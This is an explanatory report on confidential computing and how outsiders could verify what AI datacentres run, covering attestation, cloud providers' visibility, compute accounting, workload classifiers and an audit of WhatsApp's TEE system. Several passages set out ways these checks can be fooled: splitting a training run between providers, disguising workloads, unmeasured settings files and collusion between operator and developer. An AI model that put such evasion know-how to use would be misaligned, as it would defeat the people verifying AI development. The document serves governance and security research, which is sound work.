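# Confidential computing and the verification of AI datacentres

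## What does confidential computing hide, and what do outsiders want to check?

Confidential computing is a method of running software on another party's machine without letting that party read the software or its data. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network cable, but a processor must decrypt data before it can work on them, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip or machine whose contents the hardware isolates from the software of the operator, the party that runs the machines. Vendors market the technique to hospitals, banks and other firms with sensitive data, and to AI companies that want to rent computing power without handing over their models.

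People who work on AI governance are interested in the same hardware for a different reason. If a government sets rules for the largest AI systems, or several governments agree on them, someone outside the datacentre has to be able to find out which models run there and what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists the security features of AI chips among six kinds of evidence that such a check could use, alongside external monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers.

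The two uses conflict, because an operator that cannot see its customers' work cannot report on it. But confidential computing also creates a new kind of evidence, since the chips sign records of the software they load. Much of the debate is about how far someone who trusts neither the operator nor its customers can rely on those records.

### The parties, in one example

In this hypothetical example, a company has no datacentre of its own. It rented 7,200 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing for AI) from a cloud company for three months to train a large language model, and it now rents the same machines to answer questions from the public. A rule forbids the wide release of any model of this size until it has passed tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

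The cloud company is the operator. The company that built the model is the model developer and also the operator's customer, and the people who type questions are its users. The verifier checks that the developer kept the rule, and the prover is the party whose claims the verifier examines. In a domestic case, the prover would be the developer, perhaps together with the operator. Baker and colleagues point out that under a treaty, the prover could be a government that answers for the companies on its territory. Some AI companies run their own datacentres, which makes them both operator and customer.

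*Confidential Computing for AI*, from NVIDIA, the largest GPU vendor, describes why these parties distrust one another even before a verifier is involved. The developer fears that an administrator at the cloud company will copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Users fear that the developer or the cloud company will read or misuse what they type. The cloud company cannot be sure that a customer's software is free of malicious code. NVIDIA's scheme covers only the parties to a commercial contract and does not include a verifier.

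### From an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one

Cloud operators commonly divide each server into virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a separate computer with its own operating system. The program that divides the server, called the hypervisor, allots memory to each virtual machine and, in the standard arrangement, can read that memory, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the example, the weights and a user's question are both unencrypted in the server's memory while the model answers. An administrator with full privileges at the cloud company can copy them, or replace one of the programs that handle them, and the developer may never find out.

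Memory encryption is the first remedy. Most of a server's memory sits on separate chips, connected to the processor by wires. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a processor built for confidential computing encrypts data before storing them there and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The hardware generates the key and keeps it in registers that no software can read, whatever its privileges. The hypervisor still manages the memory, but it can copy only ciphertext from a protected virtual machine. Gloria Z notes that the pattern of accesses remains visible, meaning which parts of memory the program reads or writes and when.

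Encryption hides the contents of memory but does not by itself stop the host's software from overwriting them or swapping one block for another. To prevent that, the hardware has to isolate the memory by checking each access. *Elevating Security with Arm CCA*, by Garcia-Tobin and Knight, both engineers at the chip designer Arm, describes how Arm does this. A table records whether each page (a small block of memory) belongs to ordinary software or to the protected area where confidential virtual machines run. The processor checks the table on every access and returns an error if the hypervisor tries to read or write a protected page. Similar checks allow an attached device, such as a GPU or network card, to access a confidential virtual machine's memory only if that machine's software has accepted the device. The host still decides how much memory and processor time a virtual machine gets,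 so the operator can deprive the developer's software of resources or switch it off, but cannot read its memory.

None of this helps the developer if the operator can start the protected machine with altered software. The hardware therefore takes a measurement of what it loads. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file in such a way that any change to the file gives a different string. A server starts in stages, with firmware first, then a bootloader, then the kernel of the operating system. In a measured start, each component goes through the hash function before it runs, and the hardware folds the result into a register that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choosing:

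new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so altering a single file changes it.

A hash alone proves little to someone at a distance, since anybody could send the expected string. The manufacturer therefore fuses a secret key into each chip. The chip uses that key to certify a second key, which signs the hash, and a chain of certificates links the signature back to the manufacturer. Gloria Z notes that without this chain, the recipient knows only that some key signed the hash. Engineers call the signed report an attestation, and it is only as trustworthy as the vendor's protection of its keys.

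In the example, the developer sends its encrypted weights to the datacentre. A confidential virtual machine starts up, and the hardware produces signed measurements, which go to a checking service that the developer trusts. If the measurements match the expected software, a key server releases the decryption key straight into the protected memory. The weights are not readable anywhere in the operator's building until then. Intel's older technology, SGX, protected a single program that had to be written specially for it. The newer designs from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so ordinary software can run inside with little or no change.

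A TEE protects data only while the data is inside it. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant inside a TEE rented from Amazon. The assistant sends each prompt over the internet to Anthropic's Claude model. Amazon cannot read the prompts, but Anthropic can, even though the hardware has worked as designed. The hardware would also protect the developer's software whether it deleted each user's question or kept every question for ever. Someone has to read the code to find out what the software does.

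### The state of confidential computing on GPUs

A GPU has its own cores and memory, which the CPU's memory encryption does not cover. Protecting only the CPU would leave the weights exposed on the GPU, where nearly all the computing happens. NVIDIA has therefore built a confidential mode into its GPUs since the H100 (Hopper) generation. Each GPU has its own signing key, and the GPU and CPU encrypt the traffic between them.

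Early support for confidential computing on NVIDIA hardware covered one GPU at a time. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of hardware for confidential containers (packaged applications that each run in a small confidential virtual machine), still lists only single-GPU support for the H100 and H200 in the standard mode. Several of these Hopper-generation GPUs can work together only in a separate mode called Protected PCIe, which NVIDIA released for general use on eight-GPU systems. For the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's notes for driver release 580 also listed single-GPU support. In July 2026, NVIDIA wrote that its B200 and B300 systems support up to eight GPUs, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between them.

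NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain that includes its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. Elsewhere, NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE. This broader protection is partly due to a new CPU. According to NVIDIA's comparison, Vera has a confidential mode but its predecessor, Grace, does not, so the Blackwell racks that join 72 GPUs to Grace CPUs could not offer the same CPU protection.

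| Hardware | GPUs in one protected environment | Environments for 7,200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | 1 | 7,200 |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | 900 |
| B200 and B300 | up to 8 | at least 900 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 100 |

Confidential computing slows inference (running a finished model to answer requests) only modestly. NVIDIA's July post puts performance at up to 98% of normal, which is towards the favourable end of the company's own measurements. NVIDIA ran one model, Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 system with the protection off and then on, and varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Part of the loss comes from the encryption overhead on each piece of work the CPU hands to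 the GPU, which matters most for small pieces, and the rest comes from slower transfers between the two chips. Given these figures, the slowdown is a weak reason for an AI company to refuse confidential inference. The result may not apply to training, which NVIDIA did not test and in which the chips exchange far more data with one another.

Frontier training also takes far more than one rack. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" for training that runs on thousands of high-end chips for several months, and observed that leading developers were already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Google's planned clusters of Vera Rubin machines will hold up to 80,000 GPUs on a single site, or about 1,100 racks, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). Even the developer in the example needs a hundred racks. While its model trains, the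 racks keep exchanging intermediate results. This traffic passes between security domains, so the developer has to arrange its encryption separately. Anyone who wants evidence about the whole training run must gather reports from a hundred domains and establish that they belong to the same run.

### Users, regulators and rival states

The word "verifier" covers people in very different positions. The user in the example wants to know that nobody else can read a conversation, and some companies have begun to offer evidence of this. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs part of the company's AI features on servers, is due to use NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, and NVIDIA tells users that not even the system's builders can look at their data. In such designs, the app on the user's phone requests an attestation, checks it, and opens an encrypted connection only if the report is satisfactory.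 Gloria Z, who examined the published designs of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the company Tinfoil, argues that an auditor could follow much the same procedure. But the user only needs to know about the machines that handle one conversation, not what the rest of the datacentre is doing.

A domestic auditor or regulator is more likely to ask whether the developer ran the required tests properly and whether the model that passed them is the one now answering the public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried out part of this. Baker and colleagues report that it used existing confidential computing products in a pilot programme of safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. This kind of arrangement lets the developer keep its model secret and the evaluator keep its tests secret. A regulator usually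 also has other means, such as the power to demand records, and it mostly deals with firms that might cut corners for money.

A rival state is in a much worse position. It suspects another government of wanting to train powerful models in secret, and that government has the chips and all the time it needs to open them up. Gloria Z notes that it may also have influence over the vendors and a capable intelligence service. Nuclear arms control offers precedents for checking between states: the United States and the Soviet Union checked one another directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency acts as a third party. For AI, the current examples are American export controls and a draft treaty from MIRI. At the time of Baker and colleagues' paper, the export controls applied to high-end AI chips bound for more than a dozen countries and affected harmless buyers as well as military ones.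 Baker and colleagues argue that reliable evidence of how buyers use exported chips could replace some of these sweeping bans. The draft treaty sets what Gloria Z calls a "strict threshold" of 10^24 operations. At the rate she assumes, 10^15 operations a second for each GPU, the 7,200 GPUs in the example would reach that total in about 39 hours.

### The four checks

Sending questions to the public chatbot would not settle the matter for a regulator or a rival state. Some large AI systems never face the public at all. A dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and arrange for a safer model to answer them, and some rules concern the way a developer trained its model, which the answers may not reveal. Baker and colleagues start instead from declarations. The prover reports in confidence which large clusters it owns and what it has used them for, including the weights, data and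 code, and the verifier then tries to establish four things:

1. The declared work happened as declared. The developer in the example might say that it trained on one set of data when it used another, or name one model and serve a different one.
2. The declared work obeys the rule. A perfectly honest declaration can describe a violation, for instance the release of a model that never went through its tests.
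3. The known datacentres did no other large-scale work. The developer could give a truthful account of 5,000 of its GPUs and train an untested model on the remaining 2,200.
4. There are no hidden datacentres. This extends to large collections of chips scattered over many sites under a single party's control.

If all four statements are true, the prover has not broken the rule at large scale. The scheme does not cover work that needs only a handful of chips. This spares small firms and home computers from inspection, but it may also miss a dangerous model that somebody runs for a few people. A prover could also stay just below the threshold in a declared datacentre and just below it again in a hidden one, and so exceed it in total. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, for example setting the threshold for each check at half the overall one.

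A prover who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of the checks, and will presumably choose the easiest. If three checks would each expose a violation nine times in ten, but the search for hidden datacentres would succeed only two times in ten, the verifier would catch a careful cheat about two times in ten. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification scheme by its weakest part. For the same reason, better evidence from chips in a declared datacentre could leave the overall chance of detection unchanged.

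How much of this a verifier needs depends on the claim. The user needs evidence about the software at the other end of a connection and what it does with a conversation. A regulator checking whether one named model passed its tests also needs evidence only about declared work. To check whether the developer has put any untested model into wide use, the regulator has to rule out other work in the same racks and, if the developer might have machines elsewhere, look for those too. A rival state has to do all of these checks. Attestations bear most directly on declared work, because undeclared machines send no reports.

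### Protection from whom?

Confidential computing suits a customer who chose the software, knows what its measurement should be, and distrusts the operator. NVIDIA's design closely follows that situation. Its documentation describes a mode for AI companies that rent dedicated machines, in which the infrastructure's owner is outside the trust boundary while "the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted". The modes based on virtual machines and containers also exclude privileged software on the host, whoever runs it. A developer has good reason to accept the looser boundary because the administrators inside it are its own staff, but those administrators are among the people whose conduct a regulator wants to check.

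A verifier must therefore often guard against false accounts from both the operator and the customer. The two may be working together or may be the same company, and in a treaty case a government may be backing both. The verifier also has to avoid taking the model weights or the users' conversations, because a prover that expected this would have good reason to refuse it access.

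## What can a cloud provider still see when its customers' work is encrypted?

A verifier who cannot look inside the developer's software could instead question the company that rents out the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making cooperation a legal duty for these companies, which it calls compute providers. Few customers can afford to train the largest models, and most of that training happens in the datacentres of a few very large providers, so those providers already hold records about the developers a regulator cares about. Governments similarly require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transfers.

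Under the proposal, operators would protect models against theft, keep records of who uses how much computing power, check what customers say about their work, and refuse machines to customers who break the rules. In the example, the cloud company would establish who owns the developer before renting it 7,200 GPUs. It would ask what the machines were for, compare the answer with how the machines behaved, and alert the regulator if the two did not match. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators keep most of this information to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

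Heim and colleagues were writing about ordinary cloud services, and they welcomed confidential computing as a future way for customers to prove facts about their work. But confidential computing also hides information from the cloud provider, and how much it hides depends on where the information comes from.

### Five levels of information

Heim and colleagues sort what an operator can know into five levels. The outermost is the customer's identity, which covers names, addresses, bank details and the internet addresses from which people log in. The operator learns all this before any machine starts, so encrypting the machine's memory makes no difference. Customers can supply false details with or without encryption. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues recommend the kind of checks that banks run on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's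 ultimate owners.

Encryption also leaves billing records intact, so the provider can still see which machines a customer had and for how long. The customer can hardly falsify these records, because the provider allots the machines itself.

Confidential computing does not prevent the operator of a cluster (a group of linked servers) from measuring electricity use and the traffic between servers, because the operator owns the power supply and the switches. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves encrypting that traffic to applications. Even if the customer does encrypt it, the operator can still record which servers exchange data, how much and when. A customer could disguise these patterns by changing how its software runs, but Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually slow the work down.

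Inside a single server, or node, an operator may be able to see how busy each GPU's cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Confidential computing hides much of this detail.

The innermost level is the customer's code and data. Operators' terms of service generally let staff read them only with the customer's permission, to keep the service running properly, or when the law requires it. Confidential computing backs these terms with a technical barrier, so a cloud company served with a court order could hand over only ciphertext.

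| Level | Examples | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | name, owners, bank details | leaves it |
| Billing | number and type of GPUs, hours of use | leaves it |
| Cluster | power use, volume and timing of traffic between servers | leaves most of it, hides the contents |
| Node | core activity, memory traffic | weakens it severely |
| Code and data | weights, training data, software | removes it |

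### The counters that NVIDIA switches off

The loss at the node level matters because GPUs have performance counters, circuits that record what the chip is doing so that programmers can find out why their software is slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, notes that the H100's counters cover arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on the chip's links to the CPU and other GPUs. An operator with access to these counters would have something close to a direct count of the computation.

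Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that full confidential mode disables performance counters because anyone who could read them might infer what the chip was working on. NVIDIA's description of the H100's operating modes states that this mode disables all of the performance counters. A separate mode for software developers makes the counters available again, but the GPU's attestation report shows when that mode is on, so a customer who checks the report would notice if the operator used it.

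NVIDIA has closed other routes too. Most datacentre servers contain a small management processor with its own network connection. Technicians use it to restart the machine or update its firmware, and can normally get performance data from it as well. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the confidential GPUs block every such path to customer data and leave only anonymous information about the health of the card. According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), firewalls also block profiling tools such as Nsight Systems. The guide tells operators not to install the GPU's driver on the host, because that would prevent the customer's virtual machine from taking over the GPU.

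Monitoring software can still collect some information if the customer allows it. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a program that runs on enrolled machines and regularly reports clock speeds, memory in use, and slowdowns caused by heat or power limits. In a confidential virtual machine, the driver is on the customer's side, so such a program would presumably have to run inside the protected environment with the customer's agreement. Its readings would show that a GPU is active, but not how many operations it performs.

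Operators may lose less visibility than the list of closed routes suggests, because some may not collect node-level data. Heim and colleagues found that existing tools can gather this data and that some operators do so, but not that all do. Part of their evidence came from interviews with six companies between October 2023 and February 2024, too few to show how common the practice is.

### Recognising a training run from outside

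An operator cannot tell what a customer is doing just from knowing that it has thousands of GPUs. Heim and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out, called workload classification. The operator first excludes every customer whose machines could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It then runs or simulates known jobs on each remaining type of cluster, records how the machines behave, and uses the records to set thresholds or train a classifier. Large customers declare their workloads, the operator checks the declarations using the thresholds or classifier, and staff investigate the doubtful cases.

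A large training run should stand out. Heim and colleagues expected one in 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication among them and little traffic to the outside world. The operator of a confidential cluster would still know the number of chips and the volume of outside traffic. It would also see communication between servers, but it would lose most of the detail about communication within each server, and it would have to judge from electricity use whether the chips were working steadily.

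The main evidence that classifiers can tell workloads apart is several years old. In 2022, Tang and colleagues released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains node-level records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI accelerators. Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers on these records and reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Other researchers have had similar success with scientific computing jobs, sometimes using only power measurements.

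Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to a commercial datacentre. Most of the labelled examples came from jobs the researchers had run themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a real operator would encounter. The researchers had also used only a few kinds of hardware at a few scales. And an error rate of 5% may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that the customer should have reported, and the classifier errs 5% of the time on both kinds. It will flag nine or ten of the real cases and about 50 innocent ones. The initial sorting by hardware would remove some innocent jobs from the pool, but someone would still have to investigate each alarm.

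Little seems to have changed since. In April 2026, Ansari still relied on the 95% figure and noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on customers who deliberately disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads its training over several operators. Ansari found no published study of how often detection by power use alone raises a false alarm. Climate simulations and financial modelling could cause false alarms because they can also draw a lot of power for a long time.

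Confidential mode hides the most at the node level, where the MIT records were collected, so the 95% result is little guide to what an operator could learn from power and network traffic alone. Ansari mentions another promising signal, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply and add numbers, which is typically high in AI work, but measuring it requires the counters that NVIDIA disables. An operator might still do well with the remaining signals, but it would need new tests on confidential machines, including tests against customers who try to fool it.

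### Counting computation from the bill

An operator can estimate the amount of computation without knowing what it was for. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. Its simplest form uses only the billing records and an assumption about the chips:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak that the customer achieves. It is well below 1 in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

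President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 34% performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), so about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in that time. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s for the same total, period and utilisation. They do not state the peak rate they used, but their estimate implies about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. Because the estimate can depend so much on the assumed peak rate, a rule that relied on such estimates would have to fix the rate for each type of chip in advance.

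The cloud company in the example can use the same calculation to report an upper limit on its customer's computing. The customer had 7,200 GPUs for three months. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, they could have performed at most 5.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days if they had never paused. At 34% utilisation, the total is about 1.9 × 10^25. On these assumptions, the company can rule out a run of 10^26 operations on its machines without looking inside them.

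Other thresholds are harder to judge from the bill. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari notes. The developer would have passed that figure if it used the whole cluster for one model at a utilisation above about 18%, which is likely but can't be proved from the bill. An operator with access to performance counters could measure utilisation, but the operator of a confidential cluster would have to estimate it from power use, which does not rise linearly with the work done.

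The peak rate is also uncertain, because chips can work faster with less precise numbers and confidential computing hides which number format the software uses. If the developer's format doubled the peak rate, the ceiling would rise to 1.1 × 10^26 and the operator could no longer rule out a breach of the American threshold. The operator could avoid underestimating the ceiling by always assuming the fastest format the chip supports, but it would then suspect more customers.

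The total hours billed for a rental also cover failed experiments, smaller models and time spent answering users, so they set an upper limit on any single training run. This limit applies even if the customer disguises a training run as other work, because the run still uses billed hours.

Splitting the work between cloud companies is a better way to cheat. A developer could do half of a 10^26-operation run with one company, then move the partly trained model to another and finish it there. Each company would record only 5 × 10^25 operations. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A cluster that can complete 10^26 operations in 90 days performs about 1.3 × 10^19 a second from the first day, so each company would see that the customer was using unusual computing power, even though neither saw the whole run. To link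 the two halves, the companies would have to share their records or send them to the same regulator. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. This would not require access to code or data either.

### Customer identification in American law

Executive Order 14110 also required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' existence and location. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips at the rate used above. Heim and colleagues noted that some clusters able to train frontier models would fall below it.

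Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024. American operators and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes covering all foreign customers, whatever their size, and look for the people who ultimately own or control each account. Critics on a presidential advisory committee for telecommunications security had objected to such a broad measure, arguing that it would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. Heim and colleagues preferred to cover both foreign and domestic customers, but only those who use enough computing power for frontier AI. The proposed rules would not have required the cloud company to identify the developer in the example if it were American.

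The proposal also gave operators little power to intervene. The government could have made them restrict an account or cut off a whole jurisdiction only where foreign customers had shown a pattern of malicious cyber activity, so training a dangerous model would not by itself have been grounds.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That ended the order's own instructions to developers and operators but did not automatically withdraw Commerce's 2024 proposal, which is a separate document. The proposal's status since then is uncertain. It would impose this duty on American cloud companies only if it became a final rule.

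Ansari regards the order as a useful precedent because it showed that a government can administer reporting duties based on computing power. It is weaker evidence that the reports would be true, because the order stood for only about fifteen months and no one tested whether its reports were accurate when customers tried to deceive their operators. According to Ansari, the United States, the European Union and Britain all rely on figures that developers supply about themselves, and have no independent technical means of checking them.

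### Does encryption blind a useful witness?

The spread of confidential computing gives some cause for worry. It hides the chip's performance counters from the cloud provider, makes workloads harder to classify, and puts the customer's files beyond the reach of a warrant served on the provider. It also limits enforcement, because the provider cannot tell which model is in use. The provider can close a customer's account, but it cannot block one prohibited model and leave the customer's other work running.

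Even without encryption, cloud operators promised not to open their customers' files and did not normally read their code. Heim and colleagues designed their proposal with that in mind. They wanted operators to establish the type and size of a workload, and argued that information outside the customer's code and data would usually be enough for both. If so, a regulator loses little when encryption stops operators from reading that code and data.

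This second argument holds up well for the size of the work, because the operator can still see the bill, which sets a limit that the customer cannot easily evade on that operator's machines. It is less convincing for the type of work, because the research on classification used detailed records that confidential mode restricts. Heim and colleagues had already concluded that operators could not check the contents of the work, such as whether the developer ran the required safety tests, without seeing code or data, so encryption prevents a check that regulators could have made only by overriding the customer's privacy.

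Some foreign customers would prefer an operator that cannot read their data, because one that can may have to give the data to its own government. Heim and colleagues point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and to American surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A foreign developer may be more willing to let an operator report its chip-hours if the operator cannot access its model.

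Technical limits may also have postponed the conflict for the largest training runs. NVIDIA's guide from late 2025 lists GPUDirect RDMA among the features that its confidential modes did not support. This feature lets a network card move data directly to and from a GPU's memory, and large training runs use it to exchange results quickly between servers. Such runs would probably have been slower in confidential mode at that time. Newer hardware may remove this limit, and more of the work that regulators most want to see could then move into protected environments.

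### Operators with a stake in the answer

All of this assumes that the operator is willing to tell the truth about its customer. In the example, the cloud company earns rent from the developer but has no other interest in the developer's success, and it could lose its business if a regulator caught it lying. Many real operators have a larger stake in the models trained in their datacentres. Heim and colleagues cite Google, which trains its own models in its own datacentres, and Microsoft and Amazon, which had close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. They warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both companies profit when the model advances quickly.

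Billing records are much less useful when one company is both operator and customer, because they are hard to falsify only for a customer who has no control over them. There may be no invoice, only an internal record of machine allocations that the same management can edit. The company might also claim that it has no customer to report because the work is its own. Heim and colleagues would address this by applying the same duties to internal use, but the regulator would still be relying on the company to report on itself. Confidential computing makes little difference to this problem, since the records it does not hide are the ones the operator controls.

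Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny of these companies, a scheme for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, licences that depend on enough separation between an operator and the developers it serves. They also suggest that competition law could be used to limit the closest partnerships. Spot checks and a registry of chip sales would help with the narrower problem of undeclared chips. If a company had bought 50,000 chips and declared clusters containing only 40,000, the regulator could ask where the others were, but it would still have to take the company's word for what the declared chips had been doing.

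## What does an attestation prove to someone outside the datacentre?

The cloud company in the example can count its customer's chip-hours, but it has to guess what the customer did with them. The chips can supply evidence about the software itself. Suppose the developer serves its model from confidential virtual machines, each covering a server with eight GPUs. A regulator has tested the model and recorded hashes of the software and weights. An auditor in another city, working for the regulator, wants to know whether a particular server is running the same software and weights, and requests an attestation from it.

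### One attestation, step by step

Companies arrange the details differently, but Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one arrangement, in which AI models summarise WhatsApp messages on servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta runs the servers and wrote the software, and designed the system so that its own staff cannot read the messages. The auditor's request would proceed much like one from a WhatsApp user's phone.

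The auditor's computer first sends a new random number, called a nonce. A report that contains this number must have been made after the request. Without a nonce, the developer could save a satisfactory report, change the software and send the old report whenever anyone asked.

The report's main measurement dates from when the virtual machine started. The AMD chip measured the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up settings and a small start-up file system. That file system holds the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before start-up continues. The main system then checks the application and the model as it loads them. The GPU signs a separate report on its own firmware and settings. In Meta's design, software inside the virtual machine compares the GPU's report with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts the virtual machine down if they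 differ. Gloria Z notes that the virtual machine could instead attach the GPU's report to its own, which would let the auditor check it directly.

A program inside the virtual machine, the attestation agent, then creates a new pair of keys for the connection with the auditor. It puts the nonce, the certificates and the evidence about software loaded after launch into a bundle. It hashes the public key and the bundle and passes both hashes to the chip, which signs everything together:

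signed report = Sign(launch measurement ‖ firmware versions ‖ settings ‖ H(public key) ‖ H(bundle))

The chip directly attests to only the first three items. It signs the two hashes without checking what they represent, so the auditor has to rely on the launch measurement to show that the expected agent supplied them.

The auditor's software follows the chain of certificates from the signature back to AMD's root key, which it already has. AMD derives the chip's key from a secret in the chip and its firmware version numbers, so a chip with old firmware should not be able to sign as if it had the latest. The auditor rejects any firmware version below a set minimum.

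The measurements then have to match reference values, which here are the hashes that the regulator recorded during its tests. Phones running WhatsApp accept a hash if it comes with a recent signature from Cloudflare, a network company, showing that Meta entered the hash in a log that Cloudflare keeps. The phones don't store a list of reference hashes themselves.

The final step is to release secrets to a machine that has passed the checks. The developer's key server ran the same checks when the virtual machine started, and only then sent the key that decrypts the weights. Gloria Z stresses this order because a machine that received weights or messages first would hold them for a time in an unchecked environment. The auditor only needs the result of the comparison, so it stops there. According to Garcia-Tobin and Knight, producing and checking a report usually has to take no more than a few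 milliseconds.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | the chip signed the report after the request | when the software started |
| Measurements | hashes of the components they cover | inputs they do not cover, and later changes |
| Signature | the report comes from the holder of the chip's key, unaltered | where the chip is, and whether its key has leaked |
| Certificate chain | the vendor certified that key | whether the vendor deserves trust |
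| Reference values | the software is identical to a listed version | what that version does |
| Key release | a machine that passed can decrypt the weights | what its software then does with them |

### Identical software, unknown behaviour

If the hashes in an attestation match those the regulator recorded, and they cover the right files, the server started with the same software and weights that the regulator tested, byte for byte. The auditor does not have to see the weights again to confirm this. But if the regulator had recorded the hashes without testing or reading anything, a match would show only that the software had not changed, not what it does.

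A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a routine security patch changes the hash just as the removal of a safety filter would. Meta releases a new base system every week to pick up the latest kernel updates. At that rate, a regulator that tested the developer's software in January would face about 13 new versions by April. It would have to review each one or take someone's word that the changes were harmless. Meta makes this easier by logging separate hashes for the base system, the application and the model, so an auditor could see that only the kernel had changed.

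The method for hashing a model also has to be specified carefully. Engineers often store weights as less precise numbers to save memory, a step called quantisation. Gloria Z warns that a hash taken too early in the loading process may not cover properties that affect the model's behaviour. With a loosely specified method, two quite different models could even have the same hash without any flaw in the hash function.

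### A fresh report about an old event

Even a report signed a second ago contains a launch measurement that may be days or weeks old. Since the launch, a hostile user may have exploited a bug in the application. An attacker who gained control of the kernel could replace programs or alter settings, as Gloria Z points out, and the launch measurement would stay the same.

Engineers deal with this by limiting what can change after launch. Meta's virtual machines allow no remote login and store no data permanently. They load the application only at startup, so replacing it requires a restart and therefore a new measurement. Meta also restarts all of them regularly. Tinfoil, one of the companies whose designs Gloria Z examined, includes its configuration file in the launch measurement. A boot program enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the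 signed report.

These precautions work against outsiders as long as the measured software has no serious bug. They work less well against a developer that wants to be free to change what it runs, because its approved software might include an ordinary function for loading a new model while the machine is running. Using that function would not change the launch measurement, so the auditor has to know which changes the approved software allows and whether it records them in later reports.

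### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI processing

A measurement can also miss something from the start. In February 2025, before WhatsApp's service opened to the public, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways insiders at Meta could defeat it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week review by six consultants, who had the source code and access to working machines. They found 28 problems and rated eight as highly severe.

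Two of the eight came from inputs that the launch measurement didn't cover. One was a settings file, which the virtual machine read after the chip had taken the measurement. An insider could have used a setting to load extra code, such as code that copied every message to another server. The other was a set of tables that tells the operating system what hardware it has. A hostile host could have listed fake devices in these tables to gain access to protected memory. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the attestation would still have passed in both cases. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, whose values must be short and use only harmless characters. It also includes the expected hash of the hardware tables in the launch measurement.

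Other severe problems were in how attestations were checked. The phones accepted the firmware version stated in a report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so a machine with old and vulnerable firmware could have passed as up to date. The virtual machines that ran the AI models did not check the GPUs' attestations at all, so the evidence did not cover the chips that did most of the computation. Meta corrected both problems.

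By May 2025, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 problems and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, all minor, unresolved and gave its reasons. Two of the partly resolved problems were severe. Outsiders could not rebuild the software exactly from public source code, and phones could not verify that a chip was in Meta's custody.

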